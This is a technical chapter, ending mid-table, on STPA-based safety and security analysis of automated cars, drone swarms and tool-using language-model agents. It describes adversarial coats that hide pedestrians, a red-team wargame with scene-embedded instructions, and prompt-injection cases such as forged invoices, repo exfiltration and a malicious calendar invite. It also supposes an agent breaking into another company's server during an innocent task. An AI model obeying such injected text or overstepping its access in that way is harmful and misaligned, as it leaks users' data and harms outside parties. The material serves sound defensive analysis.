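### Losses and hazards

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent. For the example car, L1 is death or injury, and L2 is damage to the car or other property. The hazards come next, as states of the system that could lead to those losses:

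- H1: The car is heading for a person and can no longer stop in time (L1).
- H2: The car brakes hard or stands still where other traffic may hit it (L1, L2).

A HARA would list "fails to brake for a pedestrian" as a hazard. In STPA this is a missing command, so it appears in a later step as one of several ways the car could reach state H1.

Inverting each hazard gives a constraint on the design. For H1, the car must always be able to stop before it reaches a person in its path. No car can do this if someone steps out from behind a van five metres ahead, so the team adds a constraint that the car must still brake as hard as it can in that case. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) derive both kinds of constraint for vehicle diagnostics and software updates in *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis*.

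### Control structure

The team then draws the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. As a table, the example car's control structure looks like this:

| Controller | Commands | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker's software team | Release new weights or settings | Software in the car | Test results, collision reports |
| Driver | Brake, steer, switch the system off | Car | View of the road, dashboard warnings |
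| Braking controller | Apply or release the brakes | Brakes | Radar tracks, camera network's detections, wheel speed |

The camera network issues no commands, so the analysis treats it as a source of feedback that can be wrong. In other systems, the learned component is the controller. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps of STPA for controllers trained by trial and error, and *UniSTPA* (2025) addresses cars in which a learned system handles everything from sensor input to driving.

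Every controller also needs a process model, its internal record of the thing it controls. The braking controller's process model records whether an object is in the car's path, whether the object is a pedestrian, how much time remains before a collision, and whether the car has stopped. Only the pedestrian entry comes from the camera network.

### The four kinds of unsafe control action

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or applies it for the wrong duration. For the braking controller, the team might write:

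| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No braking command when a person is in the car's path | H1 |
| Given | Full braking when nobody is in the path | H2 |
| Badly timed | Braking command too late to stop before the person | H1 |
| Wrong duration | Brakes released before the car has stopped, with the person still in the path | H1 |
| Wrong duration | Brakes held after the path is clear, with the car on a railway crossing | H2 |

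The team has to define "too late" in seconds. A car at speed v with constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v² / 2a, so it must start braking at least v / 2a seconds before the collision would occur. At 50 km/h, that is about 0.9 seconds on a dry road with a deceleration of 8 m/s², and about 1.7 seconds on a wet road with only 4 m/s². The team uses the longer time because STPA assumes worst-case conditions.

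A person might fall as the car approaches, or fill so much of the image that the network no longer recognises them. If the controller relied only on the latest image, it would then release the brakes too early. A test that only counts detected pedestrians would not reveal this failure.

The table does not list causes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which covers the most advanced AI models, also leaves existing safeguards out of this step. This keeps a team from dropping an entry because it trusts a safeguard that nobody has examined yet.

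### Causal scenarios

In the last step, the analysts go round the control loop and look for causes of each entry. With STPA-Sec they look for deliberate ones too. For the missing braking command, the list might begin like this:

| Part of the loop | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Braking controller | Engineer typed the wrong time threshold | Forged update changes the threshold |
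| Feedback | Network misses a wheelchair user | Patterned coat hides the wearer from the network |
| Path to the brakes | Loose connector loses the command | Someone floods the car's internal network |
| Brakes | Fluid leaks from a worn hose | Someone drains the fluid |

The causes in the controller and the feedback explain why the controller gives no command. STPA analysts also have to consider the causes further along the loop, which explain why the car does not carry out a command that the controller gives.

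The team has two scenarios from the feedback row to write out in full. In the accidental one, a man in a wheelchair crosses a town street at dusk while the driver is looking at the navigation screen. The radar reports an object in the car's path, three seconds from collision. The network, whose training images contained few wheelchair users, detects no pedestrian. The controller records the object as something other than a pedestrian and does not brake.

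In the malicious scenario, someone who wants to injure a particular woman gives her a coat whose pattern hides her from the network. She crosses the same street, and the radar again reports an object three seconds away. The network detects no pedestrian, so the controller records the same wrong information and does not brake.

### Why one wrong process model serves both causes

In both scenarios the controller's code works as its programmers intended, and its command would have been right if its process model had been right. Likewise, in Young and Leveson's Stuxnet example, the controller would have given the same harmful command whether its record of the centrifuges' speed was wrong because of an attacker or a broken sensor.

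The rule that blocks commands to accelerate when the system is already at full speed needs a speed measurement from a separate source, because a rule that relied on the same false record would allow the command.

For the example car, the matching rule is that the controller must not treat an object as harmless just because the network detected no pedestrian. Engineers could add the value "unidentified" to the process model and let the radar trigger light braking for unidentified objects, which would help both the man in the wheelchair and the woman in the coat.

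The two causes still need different repairs to the feedback itself. More training images of wheelchair users would help the man, but the coat would probably still work. An attacker may also falsify more than one entry in the process model. If the coat has a lining that hides the wearer from the radar, the controller records no object at all, not even an "unidentified" one. For each entry in the process model, analysts should therefore note who could falsify it and which other entries the same action could falsify.

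### Weak guidance on deliberate causes

An analyst who has never heard of adversarial examples can follow every step above and still omit the coat from the analysis. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) argues that STPA-Sec's prompts come from safety work and offer little help in finding deliberate causes.

Schmittner, Ma and Puschner found limitations of this kind when they analysed a hybrid car's battery management. Their paper, *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016), proposes improvements, including security guide words. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) lists three of these guide words: tampered feedback, injection of a manipulated control algorithm, and intentional congestion of the feedback path. In the example car,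 they would lead analysts to consider a forged "no pedestrian" message, a forged update to the controller and a flooded data link.

The coat fits these three guide words poorly, because nobody tampers with the signal after it leaves the camera. A team whose system has a learned component in the feedback path could add "misleading scene" and "altered training data" to the list.

### Confidentiality and data flows

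Yu et al. also criticise STPA-Sec for neglecting confidentiality. They explain that analysts of a cooling system would study the command "increase the water flow" but not the security of the channel that carries it. The same gap appears when an attacker steals the camera network's weights. The team can add the loss of confidential data to its list of losses, but none of the braking commands leads to it.

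STPA-SafeSec, which Friedberg and colleagues proposed in 2017, merges STPA and STPA-Sec into one procedure. According to Yu et al., it adds security constraints and maps the abstract control structure onto real components. For the example car, the arrow labelled "detections" would map to a particular cable or network, so analysts could see which other devices share it.

Yu et al. replace the control structure altogether. Their variant, STPA-DFSec, describes the system as functions that process data, such as "encrypt" or "transmit". Analysts consider what happens if a function does not run, runs in a harmful way or takes too long. They then look for causes in five places, which suit a camera network fairly well:

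- the function itself, such as altered weights
- its inputs, such as an image of the patterned coat
- the way other software calls it, such as a program that skips images
- computing resources, such as another task that occupies the processor
- the links that carry its data, such as a blocked message to the controller

They tested the variant on a digital key, a phone that locks and unlocks a car over Bluetooth, and analysed the same key with STPA-Sec. One STPA-Sec scenario, malicious changes to the phone's software, corresponded to three in the variant: the phone skips encryption but reports success, it uses a forged key, or it runs an altered algorithm. Conversely, one data-flow scenario from the variant could correspond to several from STPA-Sec, because registering, logging in and locking the door all use the same functions.

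The STPA-Sec analysis of the key found a leak of the account name and password during registration. The team had listed leaked information as a system vulnerability at the start, so whether the method neglects confidentiality depends partly on what analysts put into the first step. The comparison also covered only one small example, which the same researchers analysed twice. They assumed that the system had no development errors or random hardware failures, so the comparison did not show whether the variant still finds accidental causes.

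### No likelihood, and a lot of work

STPA does not rank its worst-case scenarios, so it lists the wheelchair and coat scenarios together even though one may happen every month and the other never. Yu et al. recommend combining STPA with a separate rating method such as EVITA or CVSS. For the car, the team could rate the feasibility of the coat scenario with the five-factor score and judge the wheelchair scenario from data on how often the network misses wheelchair users.

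The number of scenarios also grows substantially even when the team analyses a small part of a system, according to *Cybersafety Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis and Mitigation for Mobility-as-a-Service* (Lee and Madnick, 2021), which advises starting with a coarse control structure. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and researchers have begun to automate STPA-Sec, for example for AI medical devices.

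In *A Structured STPA-STRIDE Based Security Threat Modeling Framework*, Yun identifies poor fit with existing security practice as another obstacle. To address this, Yun keeps STPA's control structure and sorts the threats with STRIDE, which security teams already know.

### Comparison with CHASSIS

Lee and Madnick applied both a method built on STPA-Sec, which they call cybersafety, and CHASSIS to over-the-air software updates for a fleet of self-driving taxis. They counted the requirements that each produced:

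| Type of requirement | Cybersafety | CHASSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial | 7 | 2 |
| Organisational and operational | 14 | 7 |
| Vehicle design | 13 | 10 |
| IT infrastructure | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 23 |

Of the 25 additional requirements, 22 concern management, operations and infrastructure. The methods produced almost the same number of requirements for the vehicle itself. The 22 arise because the control structure includes the taxi operator's managers as controllers. For example, one unsafe control action is the operator starting the service without an agreement with its network provider.

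CHASSIS gave more specific layers of defence for each component and some requirements that the STPA-based analysis lacked, such as detecting a wrong or outdated update sent by mistake. Lee and Madnick suggest using CHASSIS diagrams in a later stage of that analysis. The number of requirements does not show how much harm they would prevent. Elsewhere, the paper gives the cybersafety total as 44.

Lee and Madnick also checked their recommendations against an attack on a Jeep Cherokee, in which two researchers entered through the entertainment system and reached the steering and brakes. One recommendation was to separate safety-critical networks from the others, which would have obstructed that route. The attack was already famous when Lee and Madnick did their analysis, so this is a weak test of whether the method would have predicted it.

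### Threat modelling before or after

Torkildson and colleagues had already analysed an autonomous boat with STPA and STPA-Sec. The boat is a three-metre model of a planned cargo ship. They then added five threat-modelling techniques, one at a time, and counted the threats that STPA-Sec had missed:

| Added technique | New threats |
|---|---|
| Data flow diagram | 5 |
| Misuse cases | 2 |
| Attack tree | 1 |
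| Business process diagram | 1 |
| Diagram of social and technical dependencies | 0 |

Most of the five threats identified from the data flow diagram concerned missing encryption between components. The researchers had drawn that diagram by converting each element of the control structure, so it also left out links that played no part in control.

In a second experiment they did the security analysis before looking for unsafe control actions, and added such links, including a 4G connection. This revealed more messages that needed protection, such as those from the video cameras to the controllers. Tampering with any of these messages could lead to an unsafe control action. They recommend drawing a data flow diagram before STPA and returning to it when looking for causes.

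The advice is sensible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of order from that of practice, because the team did the security-first analysis after studying the boat. The diagram would be useful for the example car if cars send camera images back to the carmaker for retraining. An analyst concerned only with braking commands could easily leave out this link, which an attacker could use to get poisoned images into the next version of the network.

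### A wargame with a drone swarm

Neither comparison examined a learned component in detail. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) did so in an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The system was a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base under one human operator. The operator tells a language-model agent what they want, and the agent sends the drones mission commands through a server. A vision model supplies detections, and a flight control system steers the drones.

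A blue team defended the system and a red team attacked it. The blue team used STPA-Sec in the usual way, with knowledge of the design, to anticipate attacks and choose countermeasures. The red team adapted the steps for an attacker:

1. Choose the losses and hazards to bring about.
2. Work out what any such system must do, without seeing the real design.
3. Identify unsafe control actions that would lead to the chosen hazards.
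4. Devise attacks that cause those actions, preferring attacks that would work on many designs, and plan the reconnaissance they need.

In the second step, the red team listed five responsibilities: planning the mission, avoiding obstacles, turning the plan into actions, keeping the drone stable on its route, and recognising things to report. All five existed in the real system. Both teams identified the same four losses, though the blue team listed loss of life first and the red team loss of sensitive information. The hazards they identified largely matched, but the blue team missed the hazard of the drone becoming uncontrollable.

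The red team devised 21 attacks. Walsh and colleagues judged 20 relevant and 10 at least partly successful. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the attacks.

The three attacks described in detail are all meant to cause the same unsafe control action, in which the drone raises no alert although an unidentified person is present. One, in which intruders dress as friendly forces, failed because the defenders had planned to identify their own people with visual tags. In another, intruders wear adversarial patches that hide them from the vision model. The defenders had considered adversarial training and image filtering, but nobody could say whether these would be enough, so the attack needs a practical test.

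The third attack succeeded, and the blue team had no countermeasure. The drones automatically leave their route to investigate anything ambiguous, so the attackers create something ambiguous in one place and enter at another. This works even if the vision model makes no mistake. Neither testing that model alone nor searching the software for vulnerabilities would find the problem.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec gives red teams a wider view of the system than attacking the AI model alone does. Their list of 20 attacks supports this, since by a rough count only five directly target a learned model, for example through instructions placed in the scene for the language model to read. Others drain the batteries, interfere with navigation or overwhelm the operator with alerts.

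The blue team had anticipated 10 of the 21 attacks, or 48%, so its analysis was incomplete. If each attack is treated as an independent draw from those a similar red team might devise, the 95% interval for coverage runs from about 28% to 68%. Coverage of attacks in general is probably lower, because both teams used the same method and were likely to overlook some of the same things.

Walsh and colleagues report no flights and no tests on a real vision model, so a "successful" attack seems to be one that, on paper, the chosen countermeasures would not have stopped. The 10 successes out of 21 also don't mean that an attacker has a 48% chance of getting past the drones, because the attacker needs only one attack that works.

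The exercise also did not include a team that used a different method, so we cannot tell whether STPA-Sec revealed more than a threat catalogue would have. To test this, a second red team could attack the same drones using only ATLAS entries. If that team also devised the diversion, there would be less reason to credit the control diagram.

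## Hazard and threat analysis of AI agents that use tools

The operator in the drone wargame gave orders through a language-model agent. This kind of agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a mail program, a database or a web browser, in a loop. Ordinary software around the model (the harness) passes it the user's request. The model names a tool and the values to send to it, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. The loop ends when the model gives its final answer.

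An early study, *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024), applied STPA to a simpler system, a language model that answered questions about long military planning orders. It lists 17 unsafe control actions, including answers that are wrong, come too late or contain information the model is not intended to share. A wrong answer from this system could do harm only if a planner relied on it, whereas an agent can send an email or delete a file itself.

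### Text that acts as a command

In STPA's terms, the model is the controller, the tool calls are its commands and the tool results are its feedback. The controller's process model is mostly the text accumulated in its input. In the example car, a patterned coat can put a false entry into the braking controller's process model but cannot give the controller a new goal. An agent receives instructions and feedback as text in the same input, so a sentence in an incoming email can change what the agent does next.

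Prompt injection exploits this. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the prompt. In the indirect form, the attacker hides them in a web page, an email or a file that the agent will read later. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe three ways in which an attacker can then influence the agent:

- Hidden instructions can change which tools the agent uses, and in what order.
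- A false value can enter a correct sequence of calls. If a forged invoice contains the attacker's bank account, an agent that pays it as the user asked will pay the attacker, without any hidden instruction.
- Instructions in a tool's own description can mislead the model before it has called anything.

The effect can also be delayed. An agent that saves the invoice on Monday may pay it on Tuesday, when the user asks about "the invoice we discussed yesterday".

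*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) distinguishes attacks that disrupt the user's task from attacks that preserve it. The user may not notice the second kind. In one example, the agent sends a report to the user's supervisor as requested, but also sends it to the attacker. A test that only checks whether the supervisor received the report would miss the attack.

Vague requests make agents easier to attack. In tests reported in *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended model doing banking tasks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the most up to the agent and 13.9% of the time when it left the least.

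### Harmless calls in a harmful order

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which hidden instructions made a coding agent read files from a private GitHub repository and then publish their contents in a public one. Reading files and publishing code are both normal work for such an agent. An analyst using an FMVEA-style worksheet with one line per tool could easily rate each call as harmless and miss the harm that comes from combining them.

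Sometimes even the full text of a tool call is not enough to judge it. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that has to reorder a shirt from the user's order history. While looking for a verification code in the user's email, the agent reads a message telling it to buy something else. The order for the second product has the same form as the order for the shirt, so only the origin of the product number reveals the problem.

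### The calendar agent: from stakeholders to rules

Doshi and colleagues use a calendar agent to show how engineers can find such problems in advance. The agent resolves scheduling conflicts after each change to a user's calendar. It has one tool to list events, one to change an event and one to send email.

In their example, the user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it overlaps with a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the people in the meeting and reveals the reason for the change, even though no attacker is involved.

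Their adaptation of STPA starts with the people the agent affects. For each of them, the engineers list what the person values and invert it into a loss. They then look for behaviour that could cause the loss:

| Stakeholder | Value | Loss | Behaviour that could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Privacy | Others learn private information | Agent includes private details in an email |
| Other attendees | Timely communication | They learn of a change too late | Agent moves an event and tells nobody |

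The engineers write requirements based on the losses that matter enough to address. The first is that notification emails contain only an event's time, location, title and description, and no private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user authorises it. The second is that the agent promptly notifies all other attendees whenever it changes an event.

A model may interpret such sentences differently each time, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into rules that software can check:

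- **Information-flow rule:** Event details are private to the people attending the event, and anything derived from them is at least as private. No email may contain data that its recipient is not entitled to see.
- **Ordering rule:** Directly after each change to an event, the agent must send one email to every attendee.

Software outside the model would check each tool call against the rules before the call runs. The model could still propose a forbidden email, but the software would block it.

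### How information-flow control works

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as a program uses the data. Girrens and Wang give each value two labels, C for how confidential it is and I for its integrity, meaning how far the system can trust it. Data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(s) ≥ I(d)

The first condition keeps secrets away from people who should not see them, and the second keeps untrusted data out of sensitive actions. A value made from several sources gets the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them.

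For the calendar, the confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read a value, and a combined value keeps only the readers its sources have in common. The user alone may read the treatment appointment, while the user and Bob may read their meeting. If the model reads both before it writes an email, then

readers(email) = {user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}

Bob is not in the set, so the rule blocks the email. Nobody has to recognise that the appointment is sensitive, whereas a second language model checking outgoing mail would have to infer this from the appointment's title.

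The same calculation blocks a harmless email saying the meeting has moved to 3 pm, because the model read the appointment before writing the email. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. Developers who accept some risk could instead permit emails that follow an approved template.

### Four tiers of enforcement

Blocking everything doubtful would make the agent useless, and asking the user about everything would teach the user to click "yes" without reading. Doshi and colleagues therefore sort flows into four tiers:

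| Tier | What the software does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the flow | Private data going into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires the flow | One email to each attendee after a change |
| Allowlist | Permits the flow without asking | First notification to each attendee after a change |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Including private information in an email |

Engineers have to check the tiers together because their rules can contradict each other. The strictest blocklist that Doshi and colleagues mention forbids the agent from sending any email after it has listed the calendar's events. If the agent must list the events to find a scheduling conflict, the blocklist forbids the notification that the mustlist requires.

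The ordering rule is also harder to enforce than the information-flow rule. An interceptor can refuse a bad email, but if the agent moves the meeting and then stops, there is no call to refuse. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that checks made call by call cannot naturally express that something must happen later. Their system checks an agent's complete plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a finite set of states and searches every path through them. In their notation, a version of the calendar rule would be

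AG(event changed ⇒ AF(attendees notified))

AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the model can repair the plan. The method assumes a loop may stop after any round, so it could wrongly reject a sound plan that emails the attendees one by one.

Another solution is to check the agent's final answer. Summers and colleagues treat that answer as a tool call, so a rule could prevent the agent from finishing until it has sent the notifications.

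### What the formal check proved

Doshi and colleagues wrote their proposal as a model in Alloy, a logic-based language for describing systems. The model contains the agent's steps, the tools and the messages between them, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. They defined a leak as private data reaching a tool without authorisation, and used Alloy to search for leaks in all sequences of steps up to a fixed length.

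Without rules, it quickly found a sequence that leaked private data in an email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none. Useful sequences remained possible, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants, so the rules do not achieve safety merely by blocking all of the agent's actions.

The search gives no guarantee about sequences longer than the limit. It also examined a model of the agent, not a running agent. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that intercepts calls, and they left tests on real tools for later. The result also depends on correct labels. They propose that every tool label its data by confidentiality and trustworthiness, but if a calendar service wrongly labels the appointment "public", the email passes the check. They acknowledge that developers would need additional reasons to trust the labels of tools from an open market.

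### One unsafe control action with two causes

In the calendar example, the unsafe control action is sending event details to someone not entitled to them. The model can do this by mistake, as it did with the treatment appointment, because it treats the reason for the change as helpful information.

An attacker can cause the same action with prompt injection. For example, a stranger might send the user a calendar invitation whose description tells the agent to reply with the user's other appointments for the week. The agent lists the events, finds the instruction and writes the email.

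One rule stops both emails because it checks where the data came from and who will receive it, regardless of why the model is sending it. The safety and security teams can share this constraint, as with the wheelchair user and the patterned coat.

The information-flow rule permits event details to go to attendees, so an attacker may still try to get around it with hidden text that tells the agent to add the stranger to the private appointment first. The information-flow rule would then allow the email, and the ordering rule would require it. A model could also add the wrong Bob by mistake. The information-flow rule covers both causes only if the attendee list is trustworthy, so the engineers need a second rule that lets the agent add people only on the user's own instruction. Enforcing this second rule requires the integrity label.

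### The cost in completed tasks

Girrens and Wang measured the price of such rules on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. In their design, the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs and never sees the tools' results, so hidden instructions cannot rewrite the plan. A checker then follows the labels through the plan and rejects it if any flow breaks a rule. They also split the tasks into series of linked requests, to test an agent that reuses earlier results:

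| Test | Label check | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Linked requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Linked requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Out of 949 attacks on single requests, the check stopped four that would otherwise have succeeded, and it reduced task completion by 24 percentage points. Most of the protection came from writing the plan first. However, the attack Girrens and Wang used mainly plants instructions, and they note that it is only a weak test of attacks on stored data. The check might be more useful against a false account number in a saved invoice.

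The strict integrity rule blocks many ordinary tasks because they rely on outside data. A user who asks an agent to pay an invoice wants it to use the account number on the invoice, but the rule forbids this even when the invoice is genuine. Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of these tasks by labeling individual fields separately or by adding an explicit check that raises a value's integrity.

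The response to a violation also affects how many tasks an agent completes. Summers and colleagues tested three responses on AgentDyn, a harder extension of AgentDojo. Stopping the agent at the first violation lowered task completion by 36.2 points compared with no defence, and giving it a general warning lowered completion by 10.5. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and which data it could safely use raised completion by 6.5 points, to 61%. Attack success was about zero with all three.

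Girrens and Wang rule out such retries because an attacker might exploit repeated feedback until an unsafe plan passes. The results of Summers and colleagues suggest that this caution can have serious drawbacks, but they tried only one type of attack on AgentDyn. They also generated the rules for each task with a language model and checked them against the benchmark's requirements, whereas a company would have to write rules for requests it has not seen yet.

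Fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. *AutoDojo* tested a filter that looks for injected instructions, rather than information-flow control. The filter reduced the success rate of a fixed attack to zero and cut completed tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, but newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. A zero success rate for one set of attacks may not hold against someone who studies the defence's rules.

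A flow check with a narrower purpose can interfere less with an agent's harmless tasks. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies people who extract private data from an agent through ordinary requests, without prompt injection. A check outside the model held leakage to between 0 and 3.3%, while the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The check still uses a language model to compare the protected records with the outgoing text.

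These percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and tasks. Rules on tool calls also do not protect the agent's answers. In another example from *The Devil is in the Context*, hidden text makes an agent report an invoice total of $50 instead of $500, which requires no forbidden tool call.

### Harm that no person intended

All these defences are designed for either a mistake or an attacker. An agent can also harm an outside party while it works on an innocent task. Summers and colleagues give the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models, as an example of a prohibited action by an agent, and cite the company's disclosure of a security incident in July 2026. Such a break-in can happen without any person intending harm. For example, a user might ask an agent to finish a program, and the agent might break into another company's server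 because a file there would help.

Threat analysis can miss such a case because analysts look for a person acting deliberately. Shim and colleagues assume a trustworthy agent that outsiders try to manipulate. Girrens and Wang trust the user's request and exclude alignment failures unrelated to information flow. Hazard analysis can miss it too, because engineers list only the people their system is supposed to deal with. The stakeholders listed for the calendar agent include meeting attendees, but not a company whose server the agent might reach while solving a problem.

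*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists an agent that changes files outside its task in the same threat table as prompt injection. This ensures that someone considers the case, although it is not a threat by the usual definition because no person acts deliberately.

The entry fits better in the developer's hazard analysis, because that analysis includes hazards whatever their cause. A model error, a hidden instruction or a malicious user could all lead to the state "the agent is acting on a system that nobody authorised it to touch". The engineers should also list outside parties as stakeholders, even if they cannot name them.

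The objection is that a safety team might then treat the event as a rare, isolated failure. Agents that run on the same model share its tendencies, so many of them could do the same thing at once. The security team should therefore rate the scenario as if the agent were a skilled attacker inside the network, with plenty of time and no need for a motive. That rating would justify limits the agent cannot change, such as a network that connects only to approved addresses. Checking tool calls is not enough if one of the tools runs code, because a single permitted call can contain a series of actions. Summers and colleagues leave data flows inside tools to future work.

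For the company that owns the server, the same event belongs in its threat analysis, because someone else's software broke in. The analysis needs to list AI agents among the possible attackers, and the company's defences have to work whether or not anyone meant the agents to attack.

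## Conflicts between safety and security requirements and how the two teams resolve them

Safety and security requirements can contradict each other, just as a strict privacy rule in the calendar agent could forbid an email that another rule required. These contradictions often go unnoticed because separate teams write the requirements.

### Four relations and a locked door

Torkildson and colleagues credit the usual classification of these relations to work by Piètre-Cambacédès in 2010. For the example car, it looks like this:

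| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | One requirement holds only if the other does | The network detects pedestrians as well as it did in tests only if nobody has replaced its weights |
| Mutual reinforcement | Meeting one helps to meet the other | Light braking on a radar signal helps both the man in the wheelchair and the woman in the patterned coat |
| Antagonism | Meeting one makes it harder to meet the other | A check for manipulated images delays braking |
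| Independence | Neither affects the other | Inspecting brake hoses for wear, and encrypting the driver's phone contacts |

The standard example of antagonism is a locked door that keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. Many buildings connect the lock to the fire alarm so that the door opens when the alarm sounds. Kolb and colleagues point out that an intruder can then set off the alarm to release the lock. This turns the antagonism into a dependency, because protection against burglars now depends on how hard it is to trigger a false alarm. Engineers therefore have to recheck the relations between safety and security requirements after each design change.

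*From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, found that researchers studied conflicts and impairments far more often than possible synergies, and the effect of security on safety much more often than the reverse. Two of the conflicts below involve the less studied effect of safety on security, because a safety measure gives the attacker an opportunity.

### Four conflicts in systems with learned components

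**Robust training versus ordinary accuracy.** Training the camera network to withstand adversarial patterns can make it slightly worse at detecting people in ordinary clothes. The size of the loss depends on the network, the data and the patterns, so engineers have to measure it on their own system. Suppose an ordinary network misses 6% of pedestrians and a robustly trained one misses 7%, which SMIRK's requirements would still allow. Suppose also that a particular coat hides its wearer from the ordinary network 40% of the time and from the robust one 10% of the time. If someone wears the coat in one encounter out of 100,000, then over a million encounters robust training prevents about three misses in the ten attacks and adds about 10,000 misses of ordinary pedestrians.

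With these invented figures, robust training reduces the total number of misses only if more than about 3% of pedestrians wear the coat. But for a person targeted by an attacker, it cuts the chance of a miss from 40% to 10%. The safety team will probably focus on the total number of misses, and the security team on the risk to the targeted person.

Requiring a driverless car to stop as a precaution can conflict with preventing people from immobilising it. In 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel protested against driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. KQED reported that the car then stayed where it was until someone came to remove the cone. In a video quoted by Fortune (2023), the group told viewers to make sure the car was empty first.

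In autumn 2026, a man in Denver used cones to trap robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo and threw eggs at them. Waymo recorded about 30 such incidents, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, and a prosecutor called them a civil matter.

Passengers can also be trapped. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes how a man in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo in January 2026, punched its windows, tried to lift it and shouted that he wanted to kill the three people inside. During the six-minute attack, one of them called Waymo's support line. According to The Autopian, Waymo told the passenger that he could not drive the car himself and that nobody could instruct it to move while a person stood nearby.

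The car correctly detects a cone or a person and stops, so better perception would not prevent this kind of attack. Placing a cone scores about 1 point on the attack-potential scale of ISO/SAE 21434, because a layman can do it within minutes, with ordinary equipment and no inside knowledge. That low score gives the attack the highest feasibility rating.

The same vulnerability can appear without an attacker. AP's *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026) reports that stalled Waymos blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, and that the company paused its service. A hazard analysis that treats "stopped" as a safe state would miss both attacks and power cuts as causes.

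The need for open safety documentation can conflict with the need for secrecy. A safety assessor needs to know which pedestrians the network misses, how often, and why the manufacturer considers the result acceptable. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, warn that a safety argument containing this information also shows attackers the system's weaknesses.

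Attack scores can be used to estimate how much a leaked test report would help an attacker. The attack in which a specialist designs a coat from scratch scored 28 points, 17 of them for up to six months of work. If the report showed which patterns the network misses and cut the work to under a month, the total would fall to 15, and feasibility would rise from very low to medium without any change to the car.

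**Input filtering against a fast response.** A filter that checks each image for signs of manipulation could prevent ghost braking for a photograph of a person on a metal board, but it takes time. If the car is travelling at speed v, can decelerate at a and starts braking δ seconds after the last moment at which it could still have stopped, it reaches the pedestrian at

impact speed = √(2 · a · v · δ)

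If the filter delays braking by 0.1 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h and decelerating at 8 m/s² goes only 1.4 metres further before it stops. But if it would otherwise have stopped just in front of a pedestrian, it now hits them at about 17 km/h. If the radar has tracked the pedestrian for several seconds, the car can start the check earlier and the delay does no harm, so the conflict concerns people who step out suddenly.

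### Finding conflicts systematically

Waiting for the two teams to notice a conflict is unreliable, so Pereira, Hirata and colleagues, in *Towards combined safety and security constraints analysis*, propose a procedure that searches for them. The safety team uses STPA. The security team uses NIST SP 800-30, a US guide to security risk assessment, to identify threats and vulnerabilities. The procedure has three stages:

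1. Both teams meet to agree on the system's purpose, its boundaries and the losses they want to prevent.
2. Each team works separately and turns its findings into constraints, which are statements of what the system must or must not do.
3. The teams meet again to compare the constraints, resolve conflicts, choose measures and record the result in a shared dossier.

To compare their constraints, the two teams write each one in four parts: the actor, the action, whether it is required or forbidden, and the situation. Software can then look for conflicts, where one constraint requires an action that another forbids in the same situation. It can also look for constraints that reinforce each other, so that one measure can satisfy both.

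Pereira and colleagues tried this on a revolving door with a metal detector, like those in banks. The safety team derived 12 constraints and the security team 10, giving 120 possible pairs. The software detected a conflict between a constraint that required the security guard to unlock the door in an emergency and one that prohibited the door system from unlocking it in an emergency.

The revolving door was an easy test because the researchers' own list of hazards already included both "revolving door unlocked" and "revolving door locked during an emergency", so a careful reader could have found the conflict without software. They expect the software to help more in larger systems, and report that comparing the constraints by hand was not feasible for an aircraft's flight management system.

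For a robotaxi, the corresponding constraints might be:

| Team | Who acts | Type | Action | Situation |
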